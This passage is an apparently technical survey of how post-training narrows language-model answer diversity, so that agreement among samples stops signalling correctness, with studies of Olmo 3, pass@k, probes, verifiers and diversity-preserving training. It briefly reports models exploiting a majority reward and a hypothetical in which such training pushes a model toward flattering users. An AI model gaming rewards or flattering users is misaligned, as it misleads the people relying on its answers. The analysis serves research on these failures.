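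Before training, the researchers simulated each run, using measurements of how updates to one answer affected the others. The simulations' predictions of whether the initial leader would win were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes afterwards. Their Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) was 0.057 to 0.084 lower, in a comparison that covered only runs whose outcome was uncertain in advance. The simulated probabilities were less reliable as exact values, and their errors varied between language models.

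Training on many questions together made it more common for another answer to overtake the one that initially led. The initial leader stayed ahead 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83% when the model trained on a single question of the same kind. A change of leader can raise or lower accuracy. In the smaller Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the second answer right on 113 of the 500 questions, so switching to the second answer would correct those.

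After lock-in, nearly every sample gives the same letter, so agreement no longer indicates whether the leading letters were nearly tied at first. Another training run with different random samples might have produced equally strong agreement on a different letter. Comparing several training runs could reveal this, but it would take much more compute than sampling one model. These results cover single-letter answers without written reasoning, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether they extend to longer answers.

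### How collapse spreads across questions

Lock-in on separate questions doesn't explain why a model would answer 0 to all of them. Ding offers an explanation based on a model of $N$ questions with two answers each. The logit for question $i$ has a part of its own and a part that all questions share. In a language model, the shared part could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With three samples per question, the average change in a logit is

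$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,\qquad F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of one of the two answers, $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. The first term moves the model toward the leading answer to each question. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves $p$ in the same direction for all questions, and it doesn't shrink.

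At first, the shared pushes from different questions may cancel out. Random sampling then creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as enough questions have answer probabilities between about 21% and 79%. If the model settles on answers before the imbalance becomes large, each question keeps its own answer. With more questions, settling takes longer, so the imbalance has more time to pull every question to the same answer.

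In Ding's simulations, the initial majority answer was right on 80% of questions. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for each leading answer, the critical number of questions was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial level with fewer questions, but with more it fell to chance while the reward went to 1. No simulation collapsed when every leading answer started with a probability above 79%.

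A similar pattern appears in language models. Ding cites He and colleagues (2026), who found that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led the model to exploit the reward. The theory explains why the number of problems could matter, but it can't predict these thresholds without a measurement of the shared part in those models.

Ding also tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, trained to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version that cancelled any change pushing all answers in the same direction never collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared push back in, almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. Predictions of the risk of collapse, based on the network before training, were less successful. They were on the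 right side of 50% in 71% of cases and were usually too low.

Ding then rewarded the network for keeping its answers balanced across questions. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. A check for identical answers across questions would detect the model that always answers 0, but not this kind of failure.

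### Behaviour other than factual accuracy

The two-answer dynamics would also apply if a program rewarded the most common kind of behaviour instead of the most common answer. Suppose a model flatters the user in 70% of its replies to a prompt and gives a frank opinion in the rest. Rewarding the majority behaviour would push it towards flattering the user in every reply. If it flattered the user in only 30% of replies, the same reward would push it towards frankness.

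The same kind of training could therefore reduce one fault in a model and worsen another. Agreement would rise in both cases, so a developer who measured only agreement could not tell which had happened.

### Why ordinary post-training is a weaker case

Majority-reward experiments are strong evidence that high agreement alone does not show that a model knows the answer. The reward adds no information about correctness to what the model's samples already contain. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, both runs used the same starting model and the same questions, so the difference in reward caused overconfidence to grow faster under majority rewards.

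Ordinary post-training doesn't reward agreement directly. All its stages can make answers more alike, but the examples, human judgments and automatic checks they use also supply information from outside the model, which can change its most common answer from wrong to right. The size of the effect in majority-reward experiments is therefore weak evidence of how much of the rise in agreement after ordinary post-training occurs without a matching gain in accuracy.

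The effect of preference training is the hardest to judge, because errors from raters' shared misconceptions or tastes don't cancel across a batch. Wilson and colleagues tested one existing reward model, whose scores favoured certain kinds of reply on every question. The resulting update still had an estimated cosine of 0.98 with the correct-answer update, so the bias was small on those maths problems. To measure the effect on agreement, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a reward model and one with an answer key, and compare their overconfidence at each checkpoint.

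## Separating lost diversity from gained reliability

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, ten times each, before and after post-training. Mean agreement rises from 0.62 to 0.90, and the share of questions on which the most common answer is right rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Overconfidence, the gap between agreement and accuracy, grows from 2 points to 24. Agreement rises by 28 points and accuracy by only 6, so 22 points of the added agreement are not matched by higher accuracy.

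The comparison works only if accuracy is measured on the most common answer. The accuracy of a single reply also rises when a model merely repeats its best guess more often, so using it would count some of the lost diversity as gained reliability. Both measurements have to use the same number of samples, because small samples inflate agreement. The 6 points are also a net change, so the most common answer may have become right on ten questions and wrong on four others.

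### Overconfidence and ranking

These averages don't show whether agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that after post-training all ten replies match on 80 of the questions and only five of ten match on the other 20, which gives the mean of 0.90. The 34 wrong answers could fall mostly on the 20 split questions, or they could be about equally common in both groups.

| | Errors mostly on split questions | Errors spread evenly |
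|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on the 80 unanimous questions | 14 | 27 |
| Wrong answers on the 20 split questions | 20 | 7 |
| Overconfidence | 24 points | 24 points |
| AUROC, with ties counted as half | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, with ties left out | 1.00 | 0.51 |

A user who rechecks the 20 split questions finds 20 mistakes in one case and 7 in the other, although overconfidence is the same.

The last row shows the AUROC when a researcher ignores ties, which are pairs in which the right and the wrong answer have the same agreement. In the left column, the AUROC is perfect because the score orders every remaining pair correctly, even though 14 of the 34 errors have the same agreement as all 66 right answers. Ties become more common as a model repeats itself more often, so ignoring them hides the loss the researcher is looking for.

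### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety Olmo 3 lost at each stage of training. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They drew 16 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, from grade-school maths to story-writing. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before comparing the answers.

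The main diversity score is the average distance between the embeddings of two replies to the same prompt. It is 0 if all the replies have the same embedding and near 1 if they are unrelated. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
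| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during SFT, while a large part of Instruct's came during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT examples all came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. After SFT, Think's diversity was already close to the level at which both model lines ended, so DPO removed little more. The apparent effect of a training method can therefore depend on the training before it, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to one stage.

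The two lines aren't independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. This further SFT, on broader data, raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The lines also differ in whether their training examples contain written reasoning, so the study shows that diversity varies with the data but not which property of the data matters.

RL-Zero kept almost all of its diversity but gained much less accuracy than Instruct or Think. Its six versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

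The measured loss of diversity also depends on the metric. On TruthfulQA, the average distance between embeddings fell 79%, from 0.353 in the base model to 0.075 in the final Think model. A second score in the same study, based on an entailment classifier, is 0 if the replies all entail one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and higher if they contradict one another. It was 0.97 for the base model and 0.99 for Think, so by this measure the replies had not become more alike.

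The classifier compares sentences in the same position in each reply, so it can treat two replies that make the same points in a different order as unrelated. Embedding similarity can be very high for two replies that differ only in a date. Measuring agreement requires extracting the answers and comparing them, which neither score does.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers similar to one another. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points, but diversity stayed at 0.05. They conclude that training built the loss of diversity into the model's weights, and that suppressing the reasoning never brings diversity back.

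The figures for summaries don't fit this conclusion. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts, its diversity rose from 0.161 with reasoning to 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries written without reasoning were also worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%. The conclusion holds for the maths tasks, but on some tasks the way a model generates its answer clearly affects how much the answers vary.

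The study used only one temperature for the post-trained models. For the base model, Karouzos and colleagues also tried the developers' recommended settings, with a temperature of 1 and a stricter nucleus cutoff, and found that switching from those to the study's settings reduced diversity by 11% on average. That is too small to explain a loss of 62%. But without tests at higher temperatures, we can't tell whether the post-trained models' missing answers would reappear.

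### Diversity among correct answers

A model's answers can become more alike because wrong answers drop out, which is an improvement, or because its correct answers become more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues separate these two effects on six tasks where a program can check each answer. They calculate the average distance between all 16 answers, $D_a$, and between the correct answers only, $D_c$. They use the fall in $D_c$ to estimate how much more uniform the correct answers became, and attribute the rest of the fall in $D_a$ to the removal of wrong answers.

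On GSM8K, for example, $D_a$ fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, and $D_c$ fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for 70% of the drop in $D_a$.

Most of the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report in their text are lower than those this calculation gives. The right-hand column below shows the calculated shares for the final Think and Instruct models, based on the figures in the paper's appendix.

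| Task | Share due to narrowing among correct answers, as reported | Share calculated from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: instructions with checkable requirements | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three maths sets, including GSM8K | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP: short Python programs | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval: Python functions | Under 10% | About 10% (Instruct) |

The largest mismatch is on MBPP, where the reported 38% is close to the calculated share for removing errors, so the text may have swapped the two components. Both columns support the finding that the split varies greatly between tasks, but the order of the tasks is more reliable than the exact percentages.

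These shares can't be read directly as changes in agreement. All the correct replies to a maths problem have the same final answer, so losing variety among them affects only the wording or method. That can matter to someone who wants several different proofs, but it doesn't affect the agreement score, which changes only when the mix of right and wrong final answers changes. $D_c$ doesn't measure changes in that mix.

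The part of the diversity loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the removal of errors can also include new self-consistent errors. Suppose the base model gives 16 different wrong answers to a question, and the post-trained model gives one wrong answer 16 times. $D_a$ falls sharply, but $D_c$ excludes the question because it requires at least two correct replies. The calculation therefore attributes the whole fall to the removal of errors, although all 16 replies are still wrong.

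Requiring two correct replies also means that $D_c$ covers different questions for different models. The difference is greatest on HumanEval, where the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in any of its 16 attempts, while the final Instruct model solved 98% at least once. The base model's $D_c$ therefore comes from at most 23 problems, and the finding that correct answers hardly narrowed on HumanEval is based on comparing those few problems with nearly the whole set. Including only problems that both models solved at least twice would make the comparison fair, but it would leave very few problems.

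### What voting adds

Another check is the gain from majority voting, which is the accuracy of the most common answer minus that of a single reply. A model whose replies never vary has a gain of zero. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that voting among 16 replies raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by only 0.4.

The gain also helps to explain an improvement in accuracy. Let $s$ be the accuracy of a single reply, $m$ the accuracy of the most common answer, and $g = m - s$ the gain from voting. Then the change in single-reply accuracy has two parts:

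$$\Delta s = \Delta m + (g_{\text{before}} - g_{\text{after}}).$$

The first part is the improvement in the model's best guess. The second is the improvement from giving that guess more consistently, which users of the base model could have gotten by voting across samples. The table shows both parts for three of the comparisons in the Olmo 3 study, with some figures rounded.

| Comparison with the base model | Single-reply accuracy | Accuracy of most common answer | Better best guess | More consistent guess |
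|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, GSM8K | 56% to 93% | 80.4% to 93.4% | 13 points | 24 points |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 56% to 80% | 80.4% to 87.6% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Think, MATH geometry | 20.5% to 51% | 24.6% to 55.3% | 31 points | About 0 |

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from consistency, while nearly all of the improvement on geometry came from better answers. A developer who saw only the single-reply accuracies could not tell these cases apart.

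A large consistency component isn't necessarily a problem. Think's most common answer is right on 93.4% of GSM8K problems, so even if all 16 replies always matched, the model would be less than 7 points overconfident. Full agreement on geometry would make it about 45 points overconfident. The study doesn't report mean agreement, so we can't tell how close the model comes to that.

The gain from voting reveals little about how much wrong answers vary, because if no sample is right, voting gains nothing whether the 16 replies are identical or all different. High accuracy also limits the gain, since a model that is right 93% of the time can gain at most 7 points. It is therefore better to compare models with similar accuracy. On MATH algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right on about 49% of problems with a single reply. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero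 and 7 for Think, which suggests that Think's remaining variation was less useful.

On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the models converge on the misconceptions that the questions target, and that the loss of diversity amplifies the error. But voting also reduced the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so post-training can't be the only cause. Among the final models, the drop was similar for Think (8.6% to 6.9%) and smaller for Instruct (8.1% to 8.0%).

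The share of TruthfulQA questions with at least one right answer among 16 replies is better evidence of a loss. It fell from 28.5% in the base model to 19.3% in Think and 19.6% in Instruct. Single-reply accuracy also fell slightly, so the loss did not come with a gain in reliability. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because the low accuracies suggest that the marking may have rejected many acceptable answers.

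### Variety among wrong answers

The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right, known as pass@k, is a common test for lost diversity. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on $p$, the probability that a single sample is correct, and not on how the rest of the probability is divided. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If it spreads the other 60% thinly over many wrong answers, its most common answer is right and its agreement is 40%. If it puts the 60% on a single wrong answer, its most common answer is wrong and its agreement is 60%. In both cases, pass@8 is 98%.

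Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems to compare GRPO, with rewards for correct answers, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The second method draws eight replies and trains the model on the shortest correct one. They trained three copies with each method and drew 32 samples on each of 100 new problems.

The number of different answers per problem fell by 1.3 on average with GRPO and rose by about 0.6 with rejection sampling. Pass@32 was 97% for both, so it did not reflect this difference in diversity. Single-reply accuracy was 63% with GRPO and 57% with rejection sampling.

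GRPO's higher accuracy could explain some or all of the difference in variety, since a model with fewer wrong replies has fewer chances to produce different ones. To control for this, Rath and colleagues took four wrong replies per problem from each model and counted how many were different. On average, 87% were different with GRPO and 90% with rejection sampling. In this experiment, training with verifiable rewards therefore reduced variety mostly by removing wrong answers, and only slightly by making the remaining ones more alike.

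The result may not hold for other models. The model tested was small and had already gone through instruction tuning, so much of the narrowing could have happened before the experiment began. But researchers could use the same method on any pair of checkpoints. With Olmo 3, it would show whether the post-trained models' wrong answers have become more alike, which the comparison of $D_a$ and $D_c$ leaves unclear.

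Rath and colleagues also show why a comparison of two trained models should include the starting checkpoint. On the 100 harder problems they took from MATH, GRPO beat rejection sampling on a single attempt. But the starting checkpoint did at least as well as both, so GRPO's lead came from a smaller loss in accuracy rather than a gain.

### Following the same questions

Four further checks compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same questions. Published results cover one check well and another only in part. The other two follow from the definitions of agreement and accuracy, but the studies described here don't report them.

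**Accuracy on unanimous questions.** A researcher can measure how often the answer is right when all ten samples match. In the example at the start of this section, this accuracy is 83% if the errors fall mostly on split questions and 66% if they are spread evenly. The researcher also has to report the share of questions that are unanimous. In the earlier example of sharpening by preference training, accuracy on unanimous questions falls only from 79% to 71% at $\beta=0.1$, but their share rises from 6% to 95%.

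Looking only at questions that became unanimous during post-training is more informative. Suppose there are 60, and the most common answer was right on 33 before post-training and 39 after. Agreement on these questions rose to 100%, but the most common answer was right on only six more. If the model had learned the answers, nearly all 60 would now be right. Some questions will become unanimous by chance, and sampling the base model a second time shows how many. This check is based on reasoning from the definitions, not on an experiment.

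An overall measure of overconfidence can hide opposite errors at different levels of agreement, so it helps to compare accuracy at the same level, say 90%, before and after fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues make this comparison with reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against agreement. For many of the post-trained models, accuracy is lower than agreement.

Comparing the models' accuracy at 90% agreement shows how reliable that score is for each model. It doesn't show what happened to any particular question, because post-training changes which questions have that score. Questions that used to have 60% agreement may now have 90%, which lowers the average accuracy at that level even if the model's best guess hasn't changed on any question.

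Lowering the temperature makes a base model's answers more alike without teaching it anything. A researcher could lower it until the base model's mean agreement matches the post-trained model's, then compare their accuracy and AUROC. In the opening example, the base model might reach an agreement of 0.90 at a temperature of 0.4, with its most common answer right on 61% of questions. The post-trained model has the same agreement and is right on 66%, so the lower temperature would account for only 1 point of its 6-point gain in accuracy. If the two models also have the same AUROC, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones as well in the post-trained model as in the base model at the lower temperature.

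The match is imperfect, because temperature acts on every token and can change which answer is most common. Matching models on agreement and then comparing their AUROC remains a proposal, and the nearest published test works in the other direction. Rath and colleagues cite an experiment by Yue and colleagues (2025), who raised the temperature of a model trained with reinforcement learning until its entropy matched the base model's. The gap in pass@k narrowed but didn't close, so reinforcement learning had done more than a change of temperature could undo.

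Ten identical replies to a question may only reflect its wording. Asking the question in ten different ways, once each, tests this. If the answers vary, the original agreement overstated the model's certainty. If they all match, the agreement at least doesn't depend on the phrasing, although a model that has thoroughly learned a wrong answer would also repeat it each time. The base model needs the same test for comparison, since rewording a question can slightly change its meaning and add variation of its own. This check is also based on reasoning, not experimental results.

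### Whether the missing answers are gone

An answer that no longer appears in repeated samples may still appear if the prompt asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse, where a model nearly always takes one side on a neutral prompt, from steerability, its ability to take either side when told to. A model could have a completely one-sided default and still be fully steerable.

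Dierking and colleagues studied models' values using questions where neither answer is wrong. Each question describes an everyday decision with two options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The options represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, which in the trip example is comfort with uncertainty. The researchers trained models to favour one end of each dimension, then tested them on new questions. They counted a question as steerable only if the model gave each option the higher probability when instructed to favour it.

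Three rounds of supervised fine-tuning moved Llama 3.1's default answer to the trained side on every held-out question, averaged over 12 runs. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. The model's ability to recognise which option matched a description of a given value also fell, from 76% to 11%, so it seems to have lost the opposing answers on this test.

Models that picked the trained option regardless of the instruction could still, on average, argue for the other one in free text. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, asked the model to argue for the opposing side in its own words, and had another language model rate the replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. The average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still above neutral.

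A second round of training provides stronger evidence that the loss is reversible. Dierking and colleagues took the collapsed models and trained them only on questions about which option expresses which value. Steerability rose to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side on 90% of questions, though in one of the 12 runs that share fell to 35%.

This may partly be new learning instead of recovery. The recognition questions used for training are worded much like the steering prompts, so the model may have learned to handle prompts of that kind. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with political survey questions, steerability was 46% before any training, 31% after one-sided training and 66% after recognition training. The model ended up more steerable than it started, so the recognition training must have done more than restore what was lost.

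Preference training shows more directly that a model can have a one-sided default and still be steerable. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several strengths of the KL penalty. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty ($\beta=2$) and dropped below 25% with the weakest ($\beta=0.05$). Judged only by their default answers, these models would have seemed nearly the same.

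The results apply only loosely to factual questions. Default collapse in this study is the share of questions on which the trained side is more likely, not the share of samples that match on one question. Steerability also doesn't measure uncertainty. A model told to argue that the Titanic sank in 1913 may comply even if it would otherwise say 1912 every time. Its compliance shows that it can produce the answer, but not how much probability the base model gave it.

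A test for facts would therefore have to avoid naming the alternative answer. A researcher could record the less common answers that the base model gives to each question, then ask the post-trained model for other plausible answers and check whether the same ones appear. If they do, post-training has made them rare in ordinary samples without removing them. But a list of alternatives doesn't restore the proportions that made the base model's agreement informative, because a model can name a second answer as readily for a question it always gets right as for one that split the base model's answers.

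## Signals and training methods that cope with lost diversity

If a model gives ten identical replies to each of two questions, agreement can't show which answer is more likely to be wrong. A developer can look for a different signal, sample in a way that brings out other answers, or change the training to preserve more variety in the replies.

### Probabilities and logits

Ten samples usually all match whether an answer has a probability of 97% or 99.99%, but the token probabilities show the difference in a single run. This may be why token entropy did slightly better than chance in Liu's test on single-cluster questions.

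Probabilities discard information too. The softmax function only compares logits with one another, so two candidate tokens with logits of 20 and 18 get the same probabilities (88% and 12%) as two with logits of 5 and 3. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that the level matters, because models tend to produce higher logits on inputs that resemble their training data. Their score for a cluster $C$ of sampled replies uses the logits directly:

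$$E(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\left(-z_{i,t}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the length of reply $i$ in tokens, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of the token chosen at position $t$. Lower energy means less uncertainty. If the logits average 20, a cluster of all ten replies has an energy of −20 and a cluster of seven has −14, so the score still reflects agreement. But two questions with ten matching replies each can now have different scores, such as −20 and −15.

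Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE 21B on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions. Across all questions, the AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than for semantic entropy. The table covers only the questions on which every sample had the same meaning, where semantic entropy scores 0.5 by definition. The last column shows how many wrong answers would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of the right ones.

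| Model and questions | Share of answers that were right | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese questions | 56% | 0.67 | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 75% | 0.62 | 87% |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese questions | 77% | 0.59 | 88% |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 86% | 0.66 | 83% |

The logits contain some information about errors that the samples don't show, but far too little to filter out wrong answers while keeping nearly all the right ones. Ma and colleagues also compared their score only with semantic entropy, so we can't tell whether it beats ordinary token probabilities.

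Token entropy and average log-probability can rank single-cluster answers differently, contrary to Liu's argument that the rankings must be identical, so the choice between such scores can matter. If a one-token answer has a probability of 50% and a single alternative has the other 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If the answer has a probability of 60% and 40 alternatives have 1% each, the entropy is 2.15. The 50% answer is therefore the more uncertain of the two by log-probability, but the less uncertain by entropy.

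Training also doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the cross-entropy loss. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise the network. Fine-tuning could therefore shift the level without changing any replies, and a threshold chosen for one checkpoint may not suit the next. The method takes as much compute as semantic entropy, since it needs the same samples, and it also requires the raw logits.

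### Probes that predict disagreement

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict from one run of the model whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low, so repeated sampling is needed only for training. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes at one token. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from a single greedy answer, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the counted semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained the probe to predict the group, which requires no answer key.

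The probes predicted the group with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the task. They worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Kossen and colleagues also tested TriviaQA questions with a passage containing the answer added to each. With the passages, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it was trained on questions without passages.

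When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on right and wrong labels. On new datasets, they did better, with an AUROC that was on average 2 to 11 points higher (out of 100), depending on the model. Drawing ten samples still worked better than using the probes.

When a model's samples have lost diversity, a probe trained on their semantic entropy learns to miss the same errors that the entropy misses. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, and the question is labeled low-entropy along with questions the model reliably answers correctly. A probe that predicted these labels perfectly would mark the wrong answer as certain. This follows from the probe's training labels, but Kossen and colleagues did not test it.

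A predictor that imperfectly learns how much samples vary may detect errors slightly better than the samples themselves. Liu describes another such predictor, developed by Schuster and colleagues in 2026. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their training target assigns zero uncertainty to repeated errors, yet on four of seven models their predictor detected errors better than the samples it had learned from. This could happen if a question with ten identical wrong answers resembles other questions on which the samples differed.

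Liu suggests using a base model's samples as the target, or adding token entropy to the target. The base model's samples would restore uncertainty that post-training removed, but some of it would be out of date because post-training may have taught the model the answer.

### A second model

To catch more self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues add evidence from another model, the verifier. They were encouraged by how rarely such errors overlap: Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's. The verifier reads the question and the answer, and a small network trained on right and wrong answers estimates the chance of an error from the verifier's hidden state. A similar network does the same with the answering model's hidden state. The final score is a weighted average,

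$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}},$$

with the weight $\lambda$ chosen on held-out questions.

The table gives AUROCs for self-consistent errors, with probes trained and tested on the same question set. Qwen2.5 14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama 3.1 70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5 14B.

| Answering model | SciQ, own probe | SciQ, with verifier | TriviaQA, own probe | TriviaQA, with verifier |
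|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

When Tan and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on the other, adding the verifier raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. These are the best results for any method tested on errors that the model repeats in every sample.

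The smallest gain in the table, on SciQ, was for Qwen2.5 7B with a verifier from its own family. Tan and colleagues tried other verifiers for this model on the same questions. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B each had an AUROC of 0.81 on their own. Adding Qwen2.5 3B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, while adding Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, slightly more than the larger Qwen2.5 14B did. The differences are small and come from a single test, but they suggest that a verifier helps less if it shares its training with the answering model.

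Larger verifiers helped more. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the answering model's hidden state, so the hidden state added almost nothing. An open verifier needs only the text of the answer, so users could run one on replies from commercial models, whose hidden states they can't see.

A verifier is much less useful for errors that both models make. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 on errors it doesn't share and 0.50 on errors it does. Its overall AUROC is then 0.86 if a tenth of the errors are shared and 0.70 if half are. Even 0.50 may be optimistic, because a verifier that makes the same error could assign the wrong answer higher confidence than many right ones. Models can share errors because developers train them on the same web text or train one on another's output, as Olmo 3 Think's developers did. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models and is weak evidence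 about other pairs.

Tan and colleagues' probe needs only one pass through the verifier per answer. They note that methods that sample both models and compare the replies need 10 to 20 extra generations per question. But their probe must be trained on labelled answers, unlike probes that predict semantic entropy.

### Steering samples towards other meanings

Ordinary sampling finds a rare answer only by luck. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, search for other answers deliberately. The model first writes one answer. An entailment classifier then compares the answer with itself, and the program calculates how each token would have to change for the verdict to become "contradiction". It ranks possible replacements by averaging three scores:

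- how much the original token matters to the meaning of the answer;
- how strongly the replacement would push the meaning towards a contradiction;
- how probable the language model considers the replacement at that point.

The program keeps the text before the chosen token, inserts the replacement and lets the model write the rest. For example, it might replace 1912 with 1913 in "The Titanic sank in 1912".

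Because the program forces the replacement, the new answer can't count as an ordinary sample. Aichberger and colleagues multiply its weight by the probability the model gave the forced token. Suppose the main alternative has a probability of 1% on one question and 0.01% on another. Ten ordinary samples would miss it about 90% of the time on the first question and 99.9% on the second. A forced search could find both alternatives, and the questions would then look equally uncertain without the weights of 0.01 and 0.0001, which show that the model is less certain on the first.

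Aichberger and colleagues tested four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and drew ten answers per question. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model. The middle column shows results for ordinary samples with the standard entropy formula in place of Kuhn and colleagues' estimator.

| Questions | Ordinary samples, Kuhn and colleagues' estimator | Ordinary samples, standard formula | Steered samples, standard formula |
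|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| CoQA | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier method came from the formula. Steering raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA across the four models, but by less than 0.01 on the other two sets. On CoQA it produced 74% more semantic clusters than ordinary sampling, yet AUROC barely changed. More variety therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which answers are right.

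The steered method also used at least 15% to 33% less computation on average, because the model doesn't have to regenerate the text before the replacement. But OPT models have had no preference training, so these results don't show how well the method works on a model whose answers have become less diverse through such training. The method could reveal alternatives that ordinary samples miss, but it can't be used to distinguish between two questions if training has made the alternatives equally improbable on both.

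Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, prompts the model for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. It works with any commercial model and does not require access to token probabilities. According to Liu, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

That figure measures variety, not whether the stated probabilities match the chance of being right. Because the prompt asks for several answers, the model will usually give more than one, even when ordinary sampling would produce the same answer every time. Any information about correctness must therefore come from the stated probabilities, but the model generates these as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer. A researcher could test them by comparing the probability stated for the top answer with accuracy, especially on questions where ordinary samples all agree.

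### Preference training that keeps more variety

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy $H(\pi)$ and the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. A larger $\alpha$ flattens the distribution over whole replies, so Slocum and colleagues call $\alpha/\beta$ a global temperature. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so raising it gives a long reply many chances to include an improbable token and turn into nonsense.

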